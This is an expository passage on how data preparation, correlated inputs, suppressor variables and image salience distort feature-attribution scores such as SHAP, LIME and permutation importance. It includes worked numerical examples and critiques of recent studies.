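Merging categories also changes feature scores. When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with race coded as Asian or not Asian, the average importance of race fell considerably. But among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature, its average score was higher than with the original categories, which an average over the whole population would hide. Choices like these could also conceal a model's reliance on a protected feature such as age or race. They found bins that moved age down the ranking while the scores still pointed to the model's original prediction for at least 88% of people.

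### What SHAP explains when the model stays fixed

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, worked out what happens when an analyst bins a feature without retraining the model. Let f be the model, q the step that replaces an age with the midpoint of its bin, x the person and B the background data. Then

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\mathrm{SHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B))$$

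The left side explains the model with binning as its first step, for the original person. The right side explains the unchanged model for the same person with a binned age, against a background with binned ages. Patel proved that the two are identical for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, and found a difference of exactly zero in a numerical check on 12 people.

The proof uses the rows that SHAP builds to fill in absent features. The age in each row comes from either the person or a background example, so binning it before or after building the row gives the same result.

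For example, suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to its output for each year of age, and the background consists of people aged 25, 35, 45 and 55. Their average age is 40, so age gets a score of 0 for a 40-year-old. The analyst then divides the range from 17 to 90 into three bins of equal width and replaces each age with the midpoint of its bin. The 40-year-old's age becomes 29.2, and the background ages become 29.2, 29.2, 53.5 and 53.5, with an average of 41.3. Age now gets a score of 0.02 × (29.2 − 41.3) = −0.24. This SHAP score is correct for the binned data, because the model now receives 29.2 as the person's age.

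This equality does not hold for LIME. LIME generates variants with unbinned ages and fits a straight line to the outputs, which now change in steps at the bin edges. The line may smooth out these steps.

### Separating the effect of binning from noise

KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so a second run on the same person and model gives slightly different scores. A researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of binning, so Patel measured a noise floor, the typical change in a score when only the random seed changes.

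The model was a random forest trained on 32,561 records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained its predictions for 120 other people, first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into 3, 5 or 10 bins of either equal width or about equal numbers of people. Between two runs with exact ages, the score for age typically changed by 0.00036 with SHAP and 0.0023 with LIME. The table compares the changes after binning with these values. A change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes that noise alone produces.

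| Bins for age | Typical SHAP change | SHAP change relative to noise | LIME change relative to noise | People with a large SHAP change but the same predicted class | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 73% | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.2 | 90% | 1.7% |
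| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 85% | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 45% | 0.8% |

The predictions hardly changed. Only one to seven of the 120 people moved to the other class, and AUC on the full test set fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP score for age while their class stayed the same. Similar predictions after a preparation step therefore do not show that the explanations are also similar.

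The changes are "large" relative to a very low level of noise. With ten bins, the typical change was about a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability, too small to matter to an applicant or loan officer. With three bins of equal width, it was about two percentage points, or 5% of the combined size of all the feature scores, which could matter to someone comparing age with another feature of similar importance.

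For LIME, binning had a clearly larger effect than noise only with three bins of equal width. With ten bins, the effect was at most a tenth of the noise. An effect this small can still be real, because Patel compared exact and binned ages using the same random seed, whereas the noise floor compares different seeds. For example, if the score for age is 0.1000 with one seed and 0.1020 with another, and binning raises both by 0.0001, the effect is real but far too small to notice when comparing runs with different seeds.

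LIME's lower sensitivity to how the data are coded may partly follow from its definition, so it is weak evidence that LIME is the safer choice when an analyst is unsure which coding to use. SHAP has to divide any change in the output among the features, while LIME's linear model can absorb some of it in its constant term. LIME was also much noisier. Rerunning it on unchanged data with a different seed changed the order of the features more than binning the ages did with the seed held fixed.

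Binning age barely changed the overall rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and binned ages was at least 0.979, and for the typical person the three most important features stayed the same. With 12 features, a correlation of 0.979 results if, for example, one feature drops two places and the two below it move up. The person in the study by Hwang and colleagues for whom age fell from first to fifth is a more extreme case than the typical person here. The results are compatible because the Virginia study looked for large changes in the rank of age, used a different type of model, and split categorical features into many columns that were ranked separately. Patel kept each categorical feature in one column, so there were fewer ranks for a feature to move between.

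### What to record and rerun

To make a feature score interpretable later, analysts need to record how they prepared the data as well as which model they used. If they rebalanced the data, they should record the method and the class sizes before and after. If they binned a feature, they should record the bin edges and the value that stands for each bin. They should also note which categories they merged and whether they added up the scores of one-hot columns. For the explanation, they should record the background examples and their class mix, the number of random samples, the seed, and which people any average score covers. If they use LIME, they should also record whether they left on its default setting, which sorts continuous features into quartiles. With this setting on, LIME explains binned ages even if the model receives exact ones.

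The quickest check is to rerun the explanation several times, changing only the seed. In Patel's setup, a SHAP explanation took about 2.5 seconds, so another run for 120 people would take about five minutes. If the score for age is 0.030 in one run and 0.034 in the next, a difference of 0.003 between the scores for age and income is too small to show which matters more.

To draw conclusions about the world and not just about one model, the analyst should next retrain the model on other random samples prepared the same way. This measures how much the scores vary with the training data, which can be a lot when positives are scarce or inputs are correlated. Removing the rebalancing or changing the bins, one at a time, is useful only after these reruns, when the analyst can check whether each change shifts the scores more than resampling did. The background and the people whose predictions are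 explained should stay the same throughout, except in a separate rerun that changes the background's class mix.

Each comparison should include the sizes of the scores as well as their order, since a rank correlation can be close to 1 even when the top features and the sizes have changed. For permutation importance, repeating the calculation with AUC instead of the error rate also helps. If a feature drops in rank after rebalancing under the error rate but not under AUC, the likely cause is the threshold, and the team that planned to simplify its code has no new reason to change the plan.

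## Correlated inputs and feature rankings that change on retraining

Retraining a model can change its feature ranking even if the analyst prepares the data in the same way. Having few positive examples can cause this, as in the loan data, but it also happens in large, balanced datasets when two inputs carry nearly the same information. The training algorithm can then use either input without making the model less accurate.

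Suppose the apple grower has equal numbers of infected and healthy leaves. All the infected leaves lie on trays, and all the healthy ones hang on trees. She scales spot area and background brightness so that both are 1 for every infected leaf and −1 for every healthy leaf, which makes the two measurements always equal. The table compares four models that call a leaf infected if their output is above zero. The last two columns give the SHAP scores of spot area and background brightness for an infected leaf on a tray.

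| Model's output | Infected leaf on a tray | Infected leaf on a tree | Scores, absent values drawn independently | Scores, absent values drawn to fit the known ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Background | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 × spots − 2 × background | 1 | 5 | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four models classify every photograph in the dataset correctly, so a held-out test can't distinguish them. They differ only when the correlation no longer holds. The second model labels an infected leaf in the orchard "healthy", and the third gives it no label.

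### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The first model's average output is 0, and its output is 1 when the spot area is known. The scores therefore depend on its expected output when only the background is known. If SHAP draws the spot area from all leaves, regardless of background, that expected output is 0. Spot area then adds 1 whichever input comes first, so the scores are (1, 0). These are called marginal Shapley values. If SHAP draws only from leaves with the same background, all of which have a spot area of 1, the expected output is 1. The input that comes first then adds 1 and the other adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives (0.5, 0.5). These are called conditional Shapley values.

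As in the earlier example with spots and yellowing, marginal scores depend on each model's formula, so they differ between the four models. Conditional scores are identical for all four because the models give the same output for every leaf in the data.

If the grower wants to know whether a model uses the tray, conditional scores would wrongly suggest that the first model does. They would also suggest that the second model relies only half on the tray, although it uses nothing else. Marginal scores are right about both models, but a background score of 0 can still mislead her because it applies only to this model and this column. The next training run on the same photographs may produce the second model. And if the white tray reflects light onto the leaf and a third column records the brightness of the leaf's edge, a model can detect the tray through that column while the background column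 scores 0.

### Shuffling and impossible combinations

Marginal Shapley values and permutation importance both run the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column labels men as pregnant as often as women.

Other researchers had reported since at least 2007 that permutation importance overrates correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch attributed this to extrapolation, in which the model has to predict far from any training example. In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of these were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often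 above an input with a weight of 1.2. The error required both correlated inputs and a flexible model, since linear models ranked all the inputs correctly, and so did the forests and networks when no inputs were correlated.

A second simulation shows how this problem arises in a forest. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated inputs, both between 0 and 1. Because the two are usually close, some trees split on the second input instead of the first. Suppose a quarter of the trees use the second input for an example with the values (0.9, 0.9), and shuffling changes those values to (0.9, 0.1). Those trees now predict about 0.1 and the rest still predict about 0.9, so the forest's prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The second input looks important, although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail less predictably, because networks trained on similar data disagree more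 the farther an example is from that data.

The forest's score correctly shows that the forest would make these errors if the correlation broke, although it is misleading about the outcome. The errors matter in practice if the new combinations of inputs can occur in use. Pregnant men can't occur, but infected leaves on trees are common in the grower's orchard, even though her data contain none. Someone looking for an artefact may want the model to extrapolate in this way, which was the purpose of pasting a copyright tag onto a picture of a car.

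### Restricted shuffling and what it misses

One way to avoid impossible combinations is to shuffle only the part of an input that the others can't predict. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) improve on an earlier version of this idea. They convert each input to a normal distribution by rank, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and reverse the conversion. Suppose two converted inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and an example has the value 2 on the first. The predicted value of the second is 1.8, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the shuffled value will usually lie between 0.9 and 2.7. Free shuffling would usually give a value between −2 and 2.

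Working with ranks also keeps every new value within the range of the data, which the earlier version did not guarantee. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals if the converted inputs are jointly normal. Inputs with only two values, such as sex and pregnancy, don't fit this assumption well. The paper's second method replaces an input with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that keeps the input's correlations with the other inputs. The third moves each value only to the two ends of a narrow interval around it and measures how much the output changes.

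Restricted shuffling measures only the information that an input does not share with the others. Hooker and Mentch show what this means for a linear model. If input j has the weight β, shuffling it raises the average squared error by

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\ \text{ (free)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j\mid x_{-j})\ \text{ (restricted)}$$

The second variance is the input's variation that remains once the other inputs are known. The next table applies this to a model that adds two inputs, each with weight 1 and variance 1. It also shows how much the error rises when the analyst removes inputs and retrains the model.

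| Procedure | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one input freely | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle one input, restricted | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Remove one input and refit | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Shuffle both inputs together | 4 | 7.6 | 7.96 |
| Remove both inputs and refit | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 |

At a correlation of 0.99, restricted shuffling gives both inputs importance scores near zero, even though the model has no other inputs. The same would happen to two columns that both record the tray. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling both inputs in a pair together and refitting the model, because their joint importance can't be worked out from their separate scores.

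In real data, the choice of method for measuring importance can change a feature ranking considerably. In records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when its values were shuffled and the same forest was reused, but low when a new forest was trained on the shuffled data, probably because other weather and calendar columns could replace it.

### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

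In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model's importance score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
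- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for two correlated inputs A and B, one model scores A higher and another scores B higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts B first, which is a contradiction.

The researchers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, but almost all of its content is in the assumption that two such models exist. The proof does not involve correlation and works for any two inputs that two models rank in opposite orders.

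A separate argument, based on symmetry, connects correlation to unstable rankings. If two inputs are interchangeable, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with their importance scores swapped. A training procedure that treats all inputs alike should then produce each order half the time. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable, and the paper's data show that a high correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In a dataset of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 boosted models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate was 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs had correlations between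 0.50 and 0.86, and none was unstable.

Rankings change on retraining only if the training procedure also has some source of variation. XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds when every tree used all rows and columns, but training on different random samples of the rows made the rankings unstable again. Someone who explains a single deployed model doesn't need a ranking that is stable across retraining, so they can have one that is faithful and complete.

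Caraker and colleagues also extend the theorem to conditional Shapley values when the inputs have equal causal effects. Their argument requires a model that gives the two inputs unequal conditional scores, and no such model exists for the grower's leaves, because the two measurements are always equal. If the measurements instead followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, a model that used only spots would have marginal scores of 1 and 0, and conditional scores of 0.55 and 0.45, for a leaf with the value 1 on both. Retraining could still reverse the conditional order, which is all the theorem concerns, but each score would change by only 0.1.

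The experiments don't settle how conditional scores behave in practice, because the researchers used a software setting that they acknowledge does not compute these scores exactly. Two of their tables are also inconsistent about how different the inputs must be for their ranking to be stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and causal effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives 0%.

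### How many datasets are affected

To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% interval from 56% to 77%. They also tried other tree depths and learning rates on eight of the datasets, and between 50% and 75% were unstable.

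The survey counts a dataset if even one pair of inputs is unstable, however unimportant that pair is. This partly explains why the share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest. The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because, with 20 models, a pair with a true flip rate of 10% would cross the threshold only about a third of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that many datasets contain some unstable pair, but not that the most important inputs usually change places.

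The consequences can be serious when several similar inputs rank near the top. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model.

Neural networks were even less stable than boosted trees on the tumour data. Across 20 networks, 87% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Repeating SHAP on a single network with new background examples put only 11% of pairs above that rate, so most of the instability came from training.

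### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated input the algorithm happens to use first. Later trees keep choosing the same input, so it receives most of the importance.

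The simulation used 5,000 examples with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. The correlation within groups varied across settings, and each setting was repeated 50 times with new data. Stability was measured as the average rank correlation between the feature rankings from pairs of repetitions.

| Explained model | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
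| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

The large model became less stable as the correlation increased, as the first-mover explanation predicts. However, it was already the least stable at a correlation of zero, where inputs have no near-duplicates to compete with. It also predicted worse than the others, so overfitting may explain part of the difference. A more direct test varied only the number of trees. As trees were added, importance within a group became steadily more concentrated when measured in a single model, but not when averaged over separately trained models. The single-model result is more informative, because averaging would even out any random preference, whatever its cause.

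The mathematics supports the mechanism less well. The paper works through a case where the outcome depends only on A, and B is correlated with A. After one step that uses A, A is still the better choice by a factor of 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation. But the factor was the same before that step, so going first gave A no advantage. If A and B matter equally, simple linear boosting does the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the outcome is A + B, the correlation is 0.9 and each step makes 10% of the full correction. Both inputs start with a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. After a step that uses A, the remaining error has a covariance of 1.71 with A and 1.73 with B, so the next step uses B. The researchers acknowledge that linear boosting alternates in this way, and attribute the concentration in real models to thresholds, deep trees and the random selection of columns.

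The impossibility paper also gives a formula for the size of the bias, in which the first input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others. The researchers verified in Lean that the formula follows from their assumptions about how often trees split on each input, but those assumptions fit real models poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.3, while the measured split ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The researchers add a correction factor fitted to the data. First-mover bias is a plausible explanation with some support from simulation, but its size is hard to predict.

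### What each remedy gives up

Analysts can score correlated inputs as a group, by shuffling their columns together or adding up their SHAP scores. They should add the scores for each example before taking absolute values. The fourth leaf model's scores of 3 and −2 add up to 1, the same total as for the other three models, but their absolute values add up to 5. A group score suits radius, perimeter and area, which all measure the size of a cell nucleus. It can't distinguish a signal from an artefact in the same group. Spots and background together score 1 for every model in the leaf table, including the one that uses only the tray.

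Averaging over models keeps a separate score for each input. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains 200 models with random settings and restricts each tree to 10% to 50% of the inputs. It keeps the accurate models, selects up to 30 that rely on different inputs, and averages their SHAP scores. On the tumour data, stability was 0.38 for a single tuned model, 0.86 for a plain average over 30 seeds, and 0.93 for DASH. In the linear simulation, the plain average did as well as DASH. On a housing dataset with milder correlations, DASH raised stability only from 0.969 to 0.978, a gain that may be due to chance.

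An average describes what models trained on these data tend to use, which may differ from what the deployed model uses. If half the grower's models use spots and half use the tray, the average is 0.5 for each, but her own model may use only the tray. Averaging can also give more credit to an input that has no effect. In a simulation with one causal input and one correlated input that had no effect, the second input received 6.8% of the credit from a single model and 8.9% from DASH when the correlation was 0.9. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

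Averaging also does not remove the variation that comes from the data. In an experiment that combined seven simulated datasets with seven seeds, the dataset accounted for 38% of the variation in scores for single models and 74% for DASH. Some pairs of features also need many models before their ranking is stable. For the largest perimeter and area in the tumour data, the flip rate was still 30% when Caraker and colleagues averaged 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average probably used the same ones. By their formula, the pair needs about 120.

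Refitting without an input tests whether a model can be as accurate without it, which helps in deciding what data to collect. If accuracy stays the same without the background column, the spots are sufficient, but the original model may still have used the background. Refitting also explains a new model rather than the original, and it takes another training run for each input or group of inputs. But if the analyst already suspects an artefact, the refitted model may be the better one to deploy, provided no other column contains the same information.

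### Checking a ranking by retraining

An analyst can begin with the correlation matrix of the inputs. Caraker and colleagues group inputs whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. Because the matrix compares inputs two at a time, it can miss an input that several others determine together, such as a total. Predicting each input from all the others helps find such cases. Grouping also saves work. In a test with 500 inputs, only 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs were correlated, and the whole procedure with 20 models took two and a half minutes.

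An analyst should review the groups of correlated inputs before scoring them. Inputs that measure the same thing can share a score. If one input may be an artefact and the other is the signal, the analyst should keep them separate and look for examples in which they disagree, such as infected leaves on trees.

The next step is to retrain at least five times with new seeds, or with different random samples of the rows if the seed has no effect. The test examples should stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues changed the test examples with every seed, 162 of the 435 pairs in the tumour data were unstable, compared with 102 when the examples were fixed.

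For each correlated pair, the analyst then subtracts one importance score from the other in every model. Suppose the five differences are 0.04, −0.02, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.035. Dividing the mean by its standard error, 0.035/√5, gives a Z value of 0.63, far too low to establish which input is more important on average. The mean is only 0.28 standard deviations above zero, so if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 39% of retrained models would reverse the average order.

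Caraker and colleagues treat a pair of features as stable once Z reaches 1.96. With only five models, the cut-off should be about 2.8, because the standard deviation is uncertain. A high Z also does not mean that a single model's ranking is reliable, since Z grows with the number of models while the chance of a reversal stays the same. If the mean difference is half the standard deviation, 25 models give a Z of 2.5, but 31% of single models still reverse the order.

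Two shortcuts are less dependable. One compares how many trees in a single boosted model split on each input. On the tumour data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs, so retraining is still worthwhile when it flags nothing. The other, Caraker and colleagues' feature stability index, divides the spread of an input's SHAP scores across models by that input's importance. In their simulation, the index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance, so it largely repeats the importance ranking in reverse.

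If the retrained models do not rank the inputs in a consistent order, the analyst can report the inputs as tied and give their score as a group. If the explanation is for a decision by one deployed model, the report should still include that model's own scores, along with the share of retrained models that reverse its order.

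## Inputs that carry no information about the class but still receive high scores

Suppressors are inputs that help a model only by cancelling noise in another input. They can rank near the top in every retrained model even though they carry no information about the class by themselves.

### A grey card that corrects for the light

Suppose the grower now photographs every leaf on the tree, half of which are infected, and measures how yellow each one looks. Infection makes a leaf look yellower, but evening light does too, so she also hangs a grey card beside each leaf and measures how yellow the card looks. Let z be 1 for an infected leaf and −1 for a healthy one, and let d be the effect of the light, which is independent of z. The leaf reading is x₁ = z + d and the card reading is x₂ = d.

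| Leaf | z | d | Leaf reading x₁ | Card reading x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, neutral light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Infected, bluish light | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy, yellowish light | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy, neutral light | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The infected leaf in neutral light and the healthy leaf in yellowish light have the same leaf reading. If d follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, a model that uses only the leaf reading is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only the card is right half the time. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right. It gives the card a weight of −1, equal in size to the leaf's weight, although card readings are the same on average for both classes.

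The card can also have the larger weight. If it picked up only a third of the colour of the light, so that x₂ = d/3, the best model would be x₁ − 3x₂. Looking only at the inputs with the largest weights therefore doesn't rule out suppressors.

Suppressors also occur in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high.

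### Which methods credit the card

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of explanation methods behave in a more general version of this example. It assumes two equally common classes and the best possible classifier, which is linear in this case. Only the first input differs between the classes. Both inputs contain normally distributed noise, which is correlated between them and has the same distribution in both classes. The grey card is the special case in which the noise in the two inputs is identical.

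The next table gives the results for the infected leaf in bluish light, with readings of −1 and −2. The last two rows describe the whole dataset.

| Method | Leaf | Card |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (relative weights) | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, absent values drawn independently | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, absent values drawn to fit the known ones | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual, change needed to reach the class boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
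| Permutation importance, rise in error rate | 50 points | 24 points |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Basic LRP also gives the leaf a score of −1 and the card a score of 2. By these scores, the card is the whole reason for the diagnosis and the leaf counts against it. Drawing absent values to fit the known ones does not solve the problem. A leaf reading of −1 alone suggests a healthy leaf, so the expected output is −0.76, and adding the card raises it by 1.76.

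Wilming and colleagues proved that only a few methods give the suppressor a score of zero, including the activation pattern and a measure of how much the average output varies with one input. These methods all use the correlations in the data, whereas most of the others rely mainly on the model. The proof covers only linear models with two inputs, but it shows that a high score does not guarantee any association with the class.

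### Turning weights into patterns

In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed the activation pattern as a remedy for linear models. The analyst multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. With unit variances for z and d, the leaf reading has a variance of 2, the card reading has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

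$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each number in the result is the covariance between one input and the model's output. The card's covariance is zero because the subtraction removed the light from the output.

The pattern shows which inputs vary with the output, and these can include inputs the model ignores. Suppose the grower also records the number of spots, which equals z plus some unrelated noise, and the model gives this column a weight of zero. The column's covariance with the output is still 1, so it gets the same score as the leaf reading.

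*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model near one example, as LIME does, then converts that model's weights into a pattern using real training examples from the same neighbourhood. In a simulation with three inputs, LIME gave the suppressor substantial importance and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

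However, the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The derivation for this simulation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the inputs are less correlated in a small neighbourhood. If the leaf and card readings were jointly normal and training examples were weighted by distance with a normal curve of standard deviation 1, the pattern would be (0.4, −0.2) before scaling. The card would still get half as much credit as the leaf. A wider neighbourhood removes more of the suppressor but is less specific to the individual example.

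*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests another possible remedy, which is to transform the inputs before training so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For the grower's readings, the symmetric version of this transformation gives weights of 0.89 and −0.45. It reduces the card's share but does not remove it, and each new column is a mixture of leaf and card.

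### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Misleading scores also have sources other than suppressors. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned or on what stands out in the picture.

They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset, two of which had a pale, translucent logo on some of the images. In the first, the logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each class and was uninformative, though a network might still need to filter it out. The third had no logos. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks (a standard type for images) on five random splits, with five sets of starting weights per split.

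The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their average AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same 80/20 pattern, but 0.79 when the logo appeared on half of each class. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 in both tests.

Clark and colleagues then explained every network's output for the same test pictures, with and without the logo. They divided the average size of the scores on the logo's pixels by the average size over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that the scores on these pixels were twice as large as the picture's average. The table averages their results for cats and dogs.

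| Logo in the training data | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ | All methods, test pictures without the logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Half of each class | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| None | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

The logo scored highest for the networks that had never seen it in training. If the scores mainly reflected learned shortcuts, the first row would stand out. The logo's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its relative score, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave the logo a value of 1.7. The results were similar when the logo's position varied.

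A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version of the data, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version reached an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures, but 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave altered pictures higher lightness scores than unaltered ones only when lightness had been a shortcut, as a user would want.

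### How far the salience result goes

The researchers also repeated the logo experiment with inverted colour values, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The pictures and the AUCs stayed essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the logo's area lower scores when the logo was present. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it higher scores.

Much of this results from how some methods calculate their scores. Integrated gradients works like the expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, but it compares each input with a single reference value, here zero. Suppose a pale pixel has a value of 0.8 and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.5, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. After inversion the value is 0.2 and the sensitivity is −0.5, so the score is −0.1, although the picture contains the same information and the prediction is unchanged. In such methods, salience largely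 reflects an input's distance from the reference. A different reference, such as typical training images, might have given different results.

Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before averaging, which discards each score's sign. A network that has learned the shortcut should treat the logo as evidence for "dog" in most pictures, while a network trained on balanced data should have no such tendency. Signed scores might therefore have separated the two networks better.

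Some of the score in the table's last row may also reflect a real effect of the logo. The networks trained without logos had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of each class had the logo, and 0.85 when the logo was mostly on dogs. The logo evidently affected their outputs, probably shifting them slightly towards "cat".

The study covers one small type of network with default settings, so it doesn't show that every heatmap merely traces edges. In the horse photographs, for example, the tag scored highly for the Fisher vector model but not for the neural network, even on the same pictures. The researchers used different variants of LRP for the two models, however, which may explain part of the difference. But the cat and dog experiment does show that a bright logo in a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the logo would probably be bright even if the model had not learned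 one.

### What a score should mean

Defenders of attributions can reply that the grower's model does use the card, since it misclassifies 24% of leaves when the card reading is replaced with a random one. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the high score is true to the model. The reader makes an error only by concluding from it that the card reading differs between infected and healthy leaves.

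Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish two questions about the data: whether an input is associated with the class by itself, and whether it adds information once the other inputs are known. The card is not associated with the class by itself but adds information once the other inputs are known, whereas a redundant input is associated with the class but adds nothing to the other inputs. Ewald and colleagues point out that no single score can measure both properties.

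Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation should tell its user before they design a method. As a minimum requirement, they propose the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input a non-zero score only if that input is associated with the class. An established requirement, sensitivity, says that an input must get a non-zero score if changing it alone from its reference value changes the output. Suppose a healthy leaf in slightly yellowish light has readings of 0 for the leaf and 1 for the card, which give an output of −1. If both reference values are 0, only the card's reading differs from its reference, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for the card. The association property requires a score of zero because the card's reading is not associated with the class, so no method can meet both requirements.

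The association property also excludes some inputs that matter. Suppose the grower has two cameras that took equal numbers of pictures of each class. One camera prints a date only on pictures of infected leaves, and the other only on pictures of healthy ones. The date and each camera are equally common in both classes, but the date and camera together determine the class. Under a strict reading of the property, neither input can be given a score, even if the model uses nothing else.

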